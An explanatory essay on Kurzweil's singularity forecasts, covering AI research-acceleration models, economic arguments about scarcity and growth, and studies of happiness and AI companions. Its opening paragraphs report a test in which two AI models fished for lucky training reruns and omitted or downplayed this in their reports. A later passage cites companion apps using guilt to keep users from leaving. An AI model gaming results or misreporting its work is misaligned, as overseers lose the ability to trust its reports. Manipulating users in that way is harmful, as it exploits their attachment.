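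Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into two existing forecasting models, but stress that the results are naive extrapolations. In the AI Futures Project's model, the chance that better research judgement alone would set off a runaway rises from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moves from mid-2030 to late 2028, some 16 years before Kurzweil's date.

The other model comes from the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate that each point on Epoch AI's capability index must add about 15 per cent to research effort before progress can sustain itself. From the speed-ups that companies report, they put the actual figure at about 9 per cent. When they include the gains from better experiments, most of their range of assumptions passes the threshold, but only if AI directs every experiment and people take no share of the research budget. If a third of the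 budget still goes to human researchers, only the upper half of the range passes, and none of it does once experiments take more than about 30 per cent.

AI companies still need those people. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless method look better. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its report. Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand.

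## Would superintelligence end scarcity?

If Allen was wrong and superintelligent machines do arrive, in 2045 or later, Kurzweil expects material scarcity to end. In his 2006 article "Reinventing Humanity", he wrote that nanotechnology would let people "manufacture almost any physical product upon demand", that this would solve world hunger and poverty, and that pollution would vanish. He argued that only technology improves affordability by the orders of magnitude needed to solve such problems.

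### The argument from cost

The promise is really a claim about costs. The price of a product has to cover labour, design, equipment, materials and energy, and Kurzweil expects each of these to become very cheap:

1. Machines as capable as people do the work and the designing, for little more than the cost of running them.
2. Machines also build the machines, so equipment costs little more than its materials and energy.
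3. Molecular manufacturing, the building of products by placing molecules with nanoscale machines, turns common elements such as carbon into finished goods.
4. Sunlight supplies the energy.

In his 2005 book, Kurzweil cited Eric Drexler's estimate that molecular manufacturing would cost 10 to 50 cents a kilogram, whether the product was clothing or a supercomputer. At that price, a 1.5-tonne car would cost $150 to $750. But wheat already sells for roughly 20 cents a kilogram on world markets, and hundreds of millions of people still go hungry. Cheap goods help only people who have some income or receive the goods in another way.

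In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil argued that prices had already begun to collapse. The oil company BP Amoco had cut its cost of finding a barrel of oil from nearly $10 to less than $1 in a decade. Processing a bank transaction online cost a penny, compared with more than a dollar with a teller ten years earlier. He called this "massive deflation" and predicted that the economy's underlying growth rate would double about every decade. Since investors were assuming steady growth, he calculated that share prices ought to triple, which would add $40 trillion to the world's wealth.

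The growth forecast has failed so far, even though computing became vastly cheaper between 2000 and 2025. Kurzweil reported that American output per worker had been growing by 2.4 per cent a year in the late 1990s. If that rate had doubled every decade from 2000, it would have reached almost 14 per cent by 2025. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, after averaging 1.4 per cent over the past decade (Fortune, 2026). Kurzweil argued that official figures understate growth by about one percentage point a year because they undercount improvements in quality, but adding that point raises the 2025 figure only to 3.7 per cent.

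### Altman's and Amodei's versions

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar promise in June 2025 in an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". He expected intelligence and energy to become abundant in the 2030s, and wrote that with these and good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He argued that as machines take over building data centres, the cost of intelligence should fall towards the cost of electricity. He also imagined making the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, then having them mine the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that produce more robots.

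Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more guarded in an October 2024 essay. He described powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre and thought it could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. But he also said it would be limited by slow experiments, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. More intelligence would achieve little where one of these was the real limit.

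Altman relies on robots that build robots, while Amodei promises cures and fast growth rather than goods on demand. Neither version depends on molecular manufacturing. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that AI could raise growth to 10 or 15 per cent a year. At 15 per cent, output doubles every five years. That would be faster than any large economy has grown for long, but people would still have to choose what to produce.

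Altman's loop of robots is easier to test than Kurzweil's assemblers, because a partial version would show up in company accounts. If machines made everything needed to make more machines, all the money spent on them would go to the owners of capital rather than to workers. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* traces each dollar spent on a product through the whole supply chain and measures the share that goes to capital. In electronics, the industry closest to AI, that share was flat or slightly falling in July 2026. The economy has not begun to close the loop, although this measure would probably not change until robots were already common.

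### The dispute over molecular assemblers

The physicist Richard Feynman suggested in 1959 that people might one day build things atom by atom. Drexler turned the idea into a programme in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* in 1992. He proposed an *assembler*, a tiny machine whose arm would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot on the product, so that a chemical bond would form only there.

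One assembler would be too slow to be useful. Twelve grams of carbon contain 6 × 10²³ atoms, and a machine that placed a billion atoms a second would need 19 million years to place them all. A trillion such machines would need ten minutes. To get that many, engineers would have to make an assembler that copies itself. After 40 doublings, one machine would become just over a trillion. Kurzweil accepted that building structures that can assemble similar structures was an essential step, and said that nobody had yet taken it.

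Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers could never work. He gave two reasons:

- *Fat fingers*: a chemical reaction involves many neighbouring atoms as well as the one being moved. An assembler would need an arm to control each of them, and so many arms would not fit into a space about a nanometre across.
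- *Sticky fingers*: atoms would bond to the arm that held them, and the arm could not let go.

Drexler replied in 2003 that he had never proposed assemblers with fingers. An assembler would bring one reactive molecule to the right place, where it would react through ordinary chemistry. The ribosome, a molecular machine in every living cell, already does something similar when it builds proteins by joining amino acids in a programmed order. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the rest of their exchange that December. Smalley answered that biological machines work in water and cannot make steel or a silicon chip, and that machines that worked any other way would need a chemistry nobody knew. Drexler said that his machines would work without water and hold molecules in place mechanically.

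The ribosome shows that molecular machines can build things. Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection also looks too strong, because Japanese researchers reported in the same year that they had used a microscope tip to remove a single silicon atom from a surface and put another one back. But he was right that nobody had demonstrated a general chemistry of this kind outside water. The US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and concluded that theory could not reliably predict how fast such systems would work, how many errors they would make or what range of products they could build. It recommended experiments.

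Since then chemists have made the most progress with molecules in liquids, the kind of chemistry Smalley considered possible. In 2013 a group at the University of Manchester reported an artificial molecular machine that joins three amino acids in a set order, but it takes hours to form each bond, while a bacterial ribosome forms more than ten a second. Three chemists won the Nobel Prize in 2016 for work on molecular machines. Biologists fold DNA into chosen shapes and design new proteins, while physicists position single atoms in silicon to make experimental electronic devices. This work is precise, but none of these devices can copy itself or build ordinary goods in bulk.

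Kurzweil also answered that human-level AI could solve any remaining design problems. That may be true if the obstacle is design, but if no suitable set of reactions exists, a more intelligent AI would only discover this sooner. Abundance doesn't depend entirely on whether assemblers are possible, because robots in ordinary factories could still make most goods far more cheaply. That would, however, fall short of the promised "almost any physical product upon demand".

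### What would stay scarce

Economists use "scarcity" to mean more than shortage or poverty. The British economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1932 that economics studies how people use "scarce means which have alternative uses". A resource is scarce if using it for one end means giving up another. A billionaire with one free evening still has to choose between a concert and dinner with a friend. A good stops being scarce only when there is enough for everyone to use as much as they want at a price of zero, as with air outdoors. By this definition, several things would stay scarce even if Kurzweil were right about manufacturing.

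Land is the clearest example of something that would stay scarce. Robots could build towers and reclaim land from the sea, but they could not add a second site with the same view over Central Park. As other goods get cheaper, people have more money left to bid for the best sites. If a beach has ten houses and a hundred families want one, a tenfold rise in everyone's income pushes up the price and still leaves ninety families without a beach house. Kurzweil expects virtual reality to supply any environment people can imagine, which might satisfy someone who only wants the view.

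Energy would stay scarce at the margin, because a joule that powers a computer cannot also make steel. If energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, it would take up even Kurzweil's 10,000-fold surplus of sunlight in 66 years. The economist William Nordhaus points out that energy use need not keep pace with output. By his figures, the energy needed for one calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the ENIAC, a computer of the 1940s. Such savings are much smaller for physical work, because lifting a tonne of ore by one metre takes at least 9,800 joules with any machine.

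More production cannot create an abundance of *positional goods*, which people value because others have less of them. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Only 1% of people can be in the richest 1%, and a place at the most selective university would no longer set anyone apart if everybody had one.

Human attention is limited by the number of people and the hours they are awake. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, wrote in 1971 that a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention, since information uses up the attention of whoever receives it. Machines could teach, nurse and listen without limit, which might satisfy many people, but not someone who wants the attention of their own mother or a living audience. Kurzweil could reply that enhanced people could attend to far more at once. That might ease the shortage of attention,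 but enhancing everyone would not increase the number of people who can come first in a competition.

### Why one scarce input matters

If nearly everything else is free, how much these leftovers matter depends on how easily people can replace what is scarce with what is cheap. Economists measure this by the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is 0.5, a 10 per cent fall in the price of one input relative to another raises its relative use by only about 5 per cent.

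Take an economy that makes everything from two inputs. A is the work that machines can do, and B is everything else. At the start there is one unit of each, and they take equal shares of cost. With an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula is:

output = 2 / (1/A + 1/B)

The table keeps B at 1 and shows output as A grows.

| Amount of A | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
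| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

If the inputs are poor substitutes for each other, making A free only doubles output. The first tenfold increase in A brings most of the gain, and a further hundredfold increase adds about a tenth to output. B's share of total cost rises from 50 per cent to 91 per cent when A reaches 10, and then towards 100 per cent. Nearly all spending would then go to land, personal attention and other parts of B.

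Two changes would raise the ceiling on output. First, people who used to produce A could move to producing B. If that doubled the supply of B, output would quadruple. Second, machines could take over tasks now in B. With the same elasticity and a fixed supply of B, making machine work free would double output if the tasks machines do initially account for half of all costs. Output would rise tenfold if they account for 90 per cent, and a hundredfold if they account for 99 per cent. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest.

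### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) looked in American data for signs of an economic singularity, which he defined as growth above 20 per cent a year. His central question was how readily information can substitute for "stuff". People still need physical goods such as food, and most production still needs labour, energy and natural resources. If information can readily replace these in production, growth can rise without limit. If consumers shift their spending towards information as it gets cheaper, growth also rises, but only towards the rate at which the information sector itself improves. If neither happens, further progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy.

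Explosive growth requires only modest assumptions. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between labour and information capital (such as computers and software), and capital that became 10 per cent more productive each year. After about 70 years, growth was too fast to fit on his chart. Robin Hanson observed in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Capital takes a growing share of income, and because the economy produces its own capital, each year's output adds more to the next year's. Wages also rise fast, growing by 200 per cent a year by year 80, although workers receive a shrinking share of total income.

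Nordhaus derived seven tests from these ideas and applied them to data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014.

| Measure | Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on goods whose prices fall fastest | Rising share | Slightly falling share |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Slight decline since 1949 |
| Capital's share of income | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
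| Price of capital goods relative to wages | Falling ever faster | Falling more slowly after 2000 |
| Capital per unit of output | Rising rapidly | Falling slowly |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Rising | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, 1.1% after 2000 |

Only two of the seven results suggested that a singularity was approaching, and both implied that it was far off. In his simulation, growth passed 20 per cent a year once capital's share of income reached about 80 per cent. That share has risen by less than half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that rate it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

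People in Silicon Valley usually object that official statistics miss the value of new digital products. Nordhaus replied that businesses buy 77 per cent of information technology, and any benefit to them shows up in the productivity of their own industries. Consumers' purchases of it come to about 2½ per cent of the economy. If the statistics understated productivity growth in these products by as much as 10 per cent a year, he wrote, they would understate total productivity growth by 0.025 per cent a year. He seems to have misplaced a decimal point, since a tenth of 2½ per cent is 0.25 per cent. The corrected figure is noticeable beside average productivity growth of 1.3 per cent a year, but far too small to amount to an explosion.

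The tests are better at detecting a singularity in progress than at ruling out a future one. In Nordhaus's own simulation, decades pass before growth goes beyond the range of the chart, and extending a slow trend in a straight line assumes that the acceleration in question won't happen. A contributor to the online discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* also objected that Nordhaus used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about how technology would change.

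The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates some of these tests every month and has added others. In July 2026 it rated six of its twelve indicators as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both continue trends that began long before today's AI, but the lab's method deliberately counts a persistent trend as evidence. Growth in output and productivity, which would matter most for abundance, was neutral. The lab dropped Nordhaus's test of capital per unit of output because the ratio might fall in a singularity if each machine produced ever more, so one of his five negative results may mean little.

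### Quiggin's knife-edge

John Quiggin reached a similar conclusion ten years before Nordhaus. In *Singularity draft review*, Quiggin (2005) asked readers of the blog Crooked Timber to comment on his review of Kurzweil's book. He reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, having realised that it already contained the analysis he wanted to apply to the current debate.

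The review reprinted in *Singularity review repost* (Quiggin, 2012) argues that progress was very fast in anything digital but close to a standstill in much of the rest. Quiggin could download many books in minutes, but the one he was reviewing took six weeks to reach him from America by surface mail, as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. A haircut or a restaurant meal took as much work as it had a century earlier, and Americans spent more time in their cars than they had a generation before.

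Quiggin saw two possible outcomes of a thousandfold fall in the price of computing. Computers might do much the same things as before at almost no cost, and their contribution to growth would then shrink towards zero. Or digital methods might take over one industry after another, and each would speed up as communications did around 1990, when its annual rate of progress jumped from 4 or 5 per cent to about 70 per cent. He wrote that a few years of such progress across the economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

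The effect of falling computing prices on economic growth depends on the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. Suppose computing accounts for 2 per cent of all spending, its price falls a thousandfold over 20 years and total spending stays the same. If the elasticity is 0.5, computing's share drops to 0.06 per cent. If it is 1, the share stays at 2 per cent, and if it is 1.5, the share rises to about 63 per cent. Steady growth continues only if the elasticity stays very close to 1, which Quiggin called a knife-edge.

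In weather forecasting, each equal improvement takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so an exponential fall in the price of computing brings only linear progress. If most problems eventually become like that, cheaper computing will never dominate the economy. In 2005 Quiggin judged the elasticity to be slightly above 1. In November 2026 he wrote that computing's share of the economy had stayed broadly constant for decades, and he asked the same question about AI, where demand is growing fast as prices fall.

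Quiggin remained unconvinced that the singularity was near, but he did not rule out unprecedented growth. He thought even a small chance of it was worth planning for. He was much more critical of nanotechnology, complaining that the word was now used for ordinary electronics with very small parts.

### What economists expect from advanced AI

The economist Charles Jones bases his forecasts on the same bottlenecks. In *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, he calls them "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks that people still do slowly will hold back those that machines do fast, perhaps for decades. American income per head has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, semiconductors and the internet spread. If AI eventually automates nearly all the weak links, Jones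 thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year.

Moll and Imas suggest asking how rich people will be at a given date before guessing a growth rate. People would need growth of 4.7 per cent a year to be twice as rich in 15 years, and 16.6 per cent to be ten times as rich. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make them a hundred times as rich as today. In the two-input example, with B fixed, making machine work free can double output if that work initially accounts for half of all costs, but output can rise a hundredfold only if the initial share is 99 per cent.

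They describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline. Growth above 10 per cent would require AI that automates research and fast automation across the whole economy. Consumers would have to keep spending on what machines make instead of moving to personal services or goods that need scarce materials. There would also have to be buyers for all the output and no destructive cyberattacks. They have bet that American growth per head will stay below 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

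Other estimates differ widely. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's institute, presents three scenarios to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts expected long-term growth at about 7 per cent a year, with substantial risk. Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the two groups still disagree widely even when they have an incentive to find common ground, and suggests that they may start from different beliefs.

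Some models produce runaway growth even if capital is a poor substitute for labour. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), firms collect data as they produce and use it to automate more tasks. More machines yield more data, which makes further machines worth building. Either process alone brings only finite growth, but together they drive output to infinity in a finite time. In the two-input example, the economy keeps moving tasks from B to A until too little of B is left to limit growth. This is the most serious challenge to the argument from bottlenecks, but it works only if machines can eventually do every task that matters. Even then, the best sites and the top ranks would be as scarce as before.

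### Enough for everyone

Kurzweil's defenders could give up the claim that scarcity will end and say instead that everyone could have enough. A person can eat only so much food and needs only so many vaccinations. In a 1930 essay about the economy of his grandchildren's time, John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only because satisfying them lifts them above others. He wrote that relative needs may have no limit, but he thought that people eight times richer might have solved the economic problem as far as absolute needs are concerned. Americans are now between seven and eight times richer than in 1930. Nordhaus sees no sign that people have all the goods they want, but Keynes's forecast about absolute needs has largely come true for most people in rich countries.

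Most of the objections don't refute this weaker claim. It doesn't require molecular assemblers, free energy or explosive growth, and positional goods are irrelevant to it. Adjusted for price differences, output per head in the United States is about three and a half times the world average. Raising the average to that level would take about 63 years if it grew by 2 per cent a year, 27 years at 4.7 per cent and nine years at 15 per cent. Even the two-input economy with poor substitution could reach that level, because its output quadruples once people move to the work that machines cannot do.

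Land and attention still matter at this level, because homes need sites and frail people need care. But a decent home does not need the best view, and robots that lift patients would give nurses more time to talk to them. The harder problem is that average living standards can rise a long way while the poorest people gain nothing. The world already grows enough grain to feed everyone, but some people cannot afford wheat at 20 cents a kilogram, and cheaper production alone will not be enough to feed them.

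## The objection from psychology

Richard Eckersley, an Australian researcher on the wellbeing of young people, doubted that people would be much happier if everyone had enough. He explained why in *Techno-Utopia and Human Values* (The Futurist, 2006), a short reply to Kurzweil's article "Reinventing Humanity".

Eckersley asked why anyone would want the future Kurzweil described. He argued that health and happiness come from being connected and engaged, through personal, social and spiritual ties that give life meaning. Close relationships matter most, he said, and isolation does the most harm. "Meaning matters more than money and what it buys," he wrote. On this view, machines might provide goods and cures, but nobody can manufacture belonging. Kurzweil had also said humanity was destined to advance until the whole universe was at its fingertips. Eckersley replied that neither evolution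 nor any human decision had set that course.

### What young people told Eckersley

Eckersley had asked audiences whether visions like the Singularity inspired them, and almost nobody said yes. In his surveys over the previous decade, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in the kind of technical fixes Kurzweil favours. About three quarters thought science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature.

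*Future Visions, Social Realities, and Private Lives* (Eckersley, 2002) describes one such survey, a 1995 poll of 800 Australians aged 15 to 24. About 55 per cent expected the new century to bring crisis and trouble, while 41 per cent thought economic and technological development would lead to peace and prosperity. When asked about Australia in 2010, 63 per cent expected a fast, competitive society centred on individual wealth, but 81 per cent would have preferred a greener, more stable one with more cooperation and a fairer distribution of wealth.

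These answers are weaker evidence against technology than they look. The poll offered two combined visions of the future, but a society could be both cooperative and technologically advanced. Eckersley himself reported, in a follow-up to his reply, that almost 70 per cent of young people saw science and technology as the best hope for meeting future challenges. Much of their worry was about who would control the technology.

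### Kurzweil's answer

Eckersley also doubted that people had lived in misery before modern technology. He wrote that life expectancy was low mainly because so many infants died, and that those who survived often had rich social and spiritual lives. He thought it made no evolutionary sense for a species to be miserable until it discovered progress.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, called this a romantic picture. Two hundred years ago people had no antibiotics, no understanding of sanitation and no social safety net, so one infection could ruin a family. He claimed that life expectancy was in the thirties even without counting infant deaths, and that Schubert and Mozart, who died at 31 and 35, were typical. As for relationships, the telephone lets people be together when far apart, and the internet creates communities based on shared interests rather than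 where people happen to live.

Both men got the past partly wrong. Europeans who reached the age of 20 around 1800 could usually expect to live until about their late fifties, so Mozart died early even for his time. But before modern medicine nearly half of all children died before adulthood, and most parents who lived long enough buried at least one. Those losses are hard to ignore when judging how rich the survivors' lives were. The evolutionary argument is also weak, because natural selection favours animals that leave offspring, whether or not they are happy.

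Kurzweil and Eckersley conflate the question of whether progress has helped people so far with the question of whether much more of it would help them again. Kurzweil's evidence about antibiotics and sanitation answers the first, and most people would agree with him. But it gives little reason to think that more progress would help someone who already has clean water, a doctor and a telephone. Eckersley's case is strongest on this second question, and he didn't need to defend the distant past to make it.

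### Does more income make people happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin noticed that richer people were happier than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become steadily happier as their country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the modern version, which is that richer countries are happier on average at any one time, but the countries that grow fastest over the long run do not gain more happiness than the others. O'Connor and Easterlin tested this on up to 123 countries. By their largest estimate, a country that raised its growth rate by one percentage point would need about 100 years to gain one point of average happiness.

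Taken literally, that estimate is less damaging to Kurzweil's case than it sounds, because growth of 15 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent would add a point in about eight years. But 15 per cent is far above the growth rates the estimate was based on.

Other economists dispute the paradox. Reason (2020) describes a 2012 analysis by Daniel Sacks, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, who found that growth raises happiness over time, with no income above which the benefit stops. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used surveys from more than 150 countries between 2009 and 2019. Among individuals, a doubling of income was associated with a gain of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. If that relationship held at every income level, a tenfold rise would add about 0.9 points and a hundredfold rise about 1.8. There would be no ceiling, but each further point would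 require about twelve times as much income as before.

When Oparina and colleagues compared whole countries, the effect of income on happiness depended on how rich the countries were. In poor countries, income raised happiness with or without controls for social conditions such as health and social support. In rich countries, it had no significant effect once those conditions were controlled for. This second result is only limited evidence against Kurzweil, because he expects technology to improve health, and a comparison between equally healthy countries leaves that benefit out.

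O'Connor doubts even the result for poor countries. He points to Nigeria, where income per head more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012 while average life satisfaction fell. He also argues that studies should cover at least ten years, and preferably more, because happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards, and this short-term change can look like a lasting effect of growth. The data from 2009 to 2019 only just meet that standard, and they begin in a recession.

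### Adaptation and comparison

The paradox has two main explanations. People may get used to what they have, or they may judge their income against other people's. The difference matters for Kurzweil's promise because adaptation would eventually erase the benefit of any gain, while comparison would erase it only for gains that everybody shares.

Lottery winners provide a test of adaptation. In a 1978 study, Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 winners with 22 other people and found no significant difference in happiness, but the sample was too small to settle the matter. A 2020 study by Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini examined a much larger group of Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were still more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, with no sign that the gain was fading, although the effect on day-to-day happiness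 was smaller.

So people do not adapt completely to having more money. But lottery winners become richer than their neighbours, while Kurzweil expects everyone to become rich. Lotteries can't show what would happen then. Comparisons between countries could, but economists still disagree about them.

Happiness can change, however. O'Connor reports that it rose in most countries over long periods, though not in step with economic growth, and Easterlin credited full employment and social safety nets. He also thought that people adapt less to their health and family life than to their possessions. If he was right, the cures Kurzweil promises would do more lasting good than the cheap products.

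### The cost of being alone

Eckersley's claim about isolation has good support. The review *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* reports that Julianne Holt-Lunstad and colleagues pooled 70 studies and found that social isolation, loneliness and living alone were each associated with a 26 to 32 per cent higher likelihood of early death. Adult death rates double about every eight years of age, so a 30 per cent higher rate is like being about three years older.

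Three years is a lot, but American life expectancy rose by about 30 years during the twentieth century, mostly because of the sanitation and medicine that Kurzweil praised. The three-year figure may also overstate the benefit of companionship, since some people are lonely because they are ill.

Kurzweil's claim that technology connects people is harder to assess. Valeria Pfeifer and Matthias Mehl analysed recordings from 22 studies in which a total of more than 2,000 people carried a sound recorder. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that the number of words people spoke per day fell by 338 each year from 2005 to 2019, a total drop of 28 per cent. Pfeifer suspects that technology drove much of the decline. Text messages have replaced some of that speech, though, so contact has declined less than speech.

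### Trials of AI companions

If machines could provide company, they would answer much of Eckersley's objection. Researchers have begun to test this with randomised trials.

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a fellow student they did not know, chatting with "Sam", a chatbot built to act as a caring friend, or writing one sentence in a journal. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only the students who texted a person became less lonely. Their loneliness fell by about 9 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for both the chatbot and the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

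Both Kurzweil and Eckersley could cite this result in support of their views. The students who benefited were using the kind of technology Kurzweil had in mind, which carries messages between people. The chatbot replaced the other person. It expressed more empathy than the human partners did but had no lasting effect on loneliness. Li suggests that the students who used it missed the chance to give support in return.

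*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports similar results for a commercial product, the companion app Replika. The researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health.

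The largest trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), also varied how friendly the machine was. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday. At first people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same weeks people grew sadder about parting from the model, especially if it had sought a relationship. About 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

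Everyone in that trial talked to an AI, so it compares kinds of AI and cannot show what people would gain by giving AI up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that directly in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, and blocked more than thirty assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for tasks and rarely for company. Even so, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

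That effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. Their mood and general wellbeing did not change. The gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations two weeks after the trial, but only 442 people answered that survey. Still, the result points to a cost that Kurzweil's reply left out: people have fewer occasions to meet when a machine makes them need each other less.

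Studies of heavier and longer use agree with the trials but are harder to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it ended up lonelier, but participants chose how long to use it, and lonely people may talk to it more. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults four times over a year and found that isolation led to slightly more chatbot use and chatbot use led to slightly more isolation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links companionship with Character.AI's chatbots to lower wellbeing about a year later, though only 439 of the original 1,182 users took part in the follow-up.

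The best evidence on the other side is about short-term relief. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports experiments in which a session with a chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger did. Dunn, who also worked on the student trial, accepts these findings and compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else. She thinks isolated old people might benefit more than students, who are surrounded by possible friends. It is not yet known whether they do. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 190 people in all, and the range of uncertainty runs from a very large benefit to a large harm.

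All of these trials used the chatbots of 2024 to 2026, mostly for a few minutes a day. Kurzweil expects machines that are people in every sense that matters. If such a machine needed its friends, they might have the chance to care for it, which Li's students missed. But companies may have little reason to build one that is good for its users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used guilt or similar tactics to keep people from leaving when they said goodbye.

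### Purpose when nothing needs doing

Eckersley's other requirement was meaning. He cited research in which a sense of purpose was more strongly linked to life satisfaction than any other attitude was. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology had gone as far as it can and society had used it well.

Losing paid work is the easier problem, since people could fill their days with sport, study and raising children, but Bostrom argues that these would lose much of their point too. Anything people do in order to get something else becomes unnecessary once there is an easier way to get it. Nobody would need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge into their brain. Even parents might wonder whether to look after their own child if a robot did it better.

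The same technology could switch off the feeling of boredom, so the main difficulty is whether a life would be worth much if the person living it felt fascinated all day by nothing in particular. Vinge had a similar worry about immortal minds that end up like repeating tape loops.

Bostrom thinks a good deal would remain. People could have great pleasure and rich experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could also create purposes by setting themselves goals that rule out the easy way, as golfers do when they use clubs instead of carrying the ball to the hole. Some purposes would come from other people. If your friend wants a song from you and not from a machine, only you can provide it.

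Chess suggests that people can keep pursuing goals they have chosen even after those goals lose any practical point. Computers have outplayed every human for about twenty years, and the game has become more popular. But chess players also have jobs, families and people who rely on them, so they don't show whether games would be enough for a whole life. Unemployment is less encouraging, because it lowers life satisfaction by more than the lost income explains, though perhaps partly because most other people are still working. Retired people, who have left work along with their peers, often do well.

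Bostrom's last source of purpose is very close to what Eckersley wanted, since it depends on people who care about one another. Abundance would not create such ties, but it would allow them and give people more time for them. The trial in which people gave up ChatGPT is a reason to doubt that they would use the time that way without some effort.

### Wish and prophecy

Other critics use psychology to explain why anyone believes in the Singularity. The Kenyon Review's *About the "Singularity"* (2013) describes it as a religious idea in which humans take the place of God. In its account, people create a being that knows everything and spreads through the universe, death disappears, and Kurzweil is the prophet. The essay adds that he promises survival with one's own mind intact, as Judaism, Christianity and Islam do, while in Hinduism and Buddhism the personality does not carry over. A reviewer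 in The New York Review of Books also saw "clear affinities" with ideas central to religion.

Kurzweil has personal reasons to hope that his forecast is right. His father died of heart disease in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22, and Kurzweil has kept his father's papers so that an AI might one day recreate him. Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he would be 97 in 2045 and needs the medical advances to come soon enough for him to live that long. He denies that he was looking for a substitute for faith and says his interest in trends was practical.

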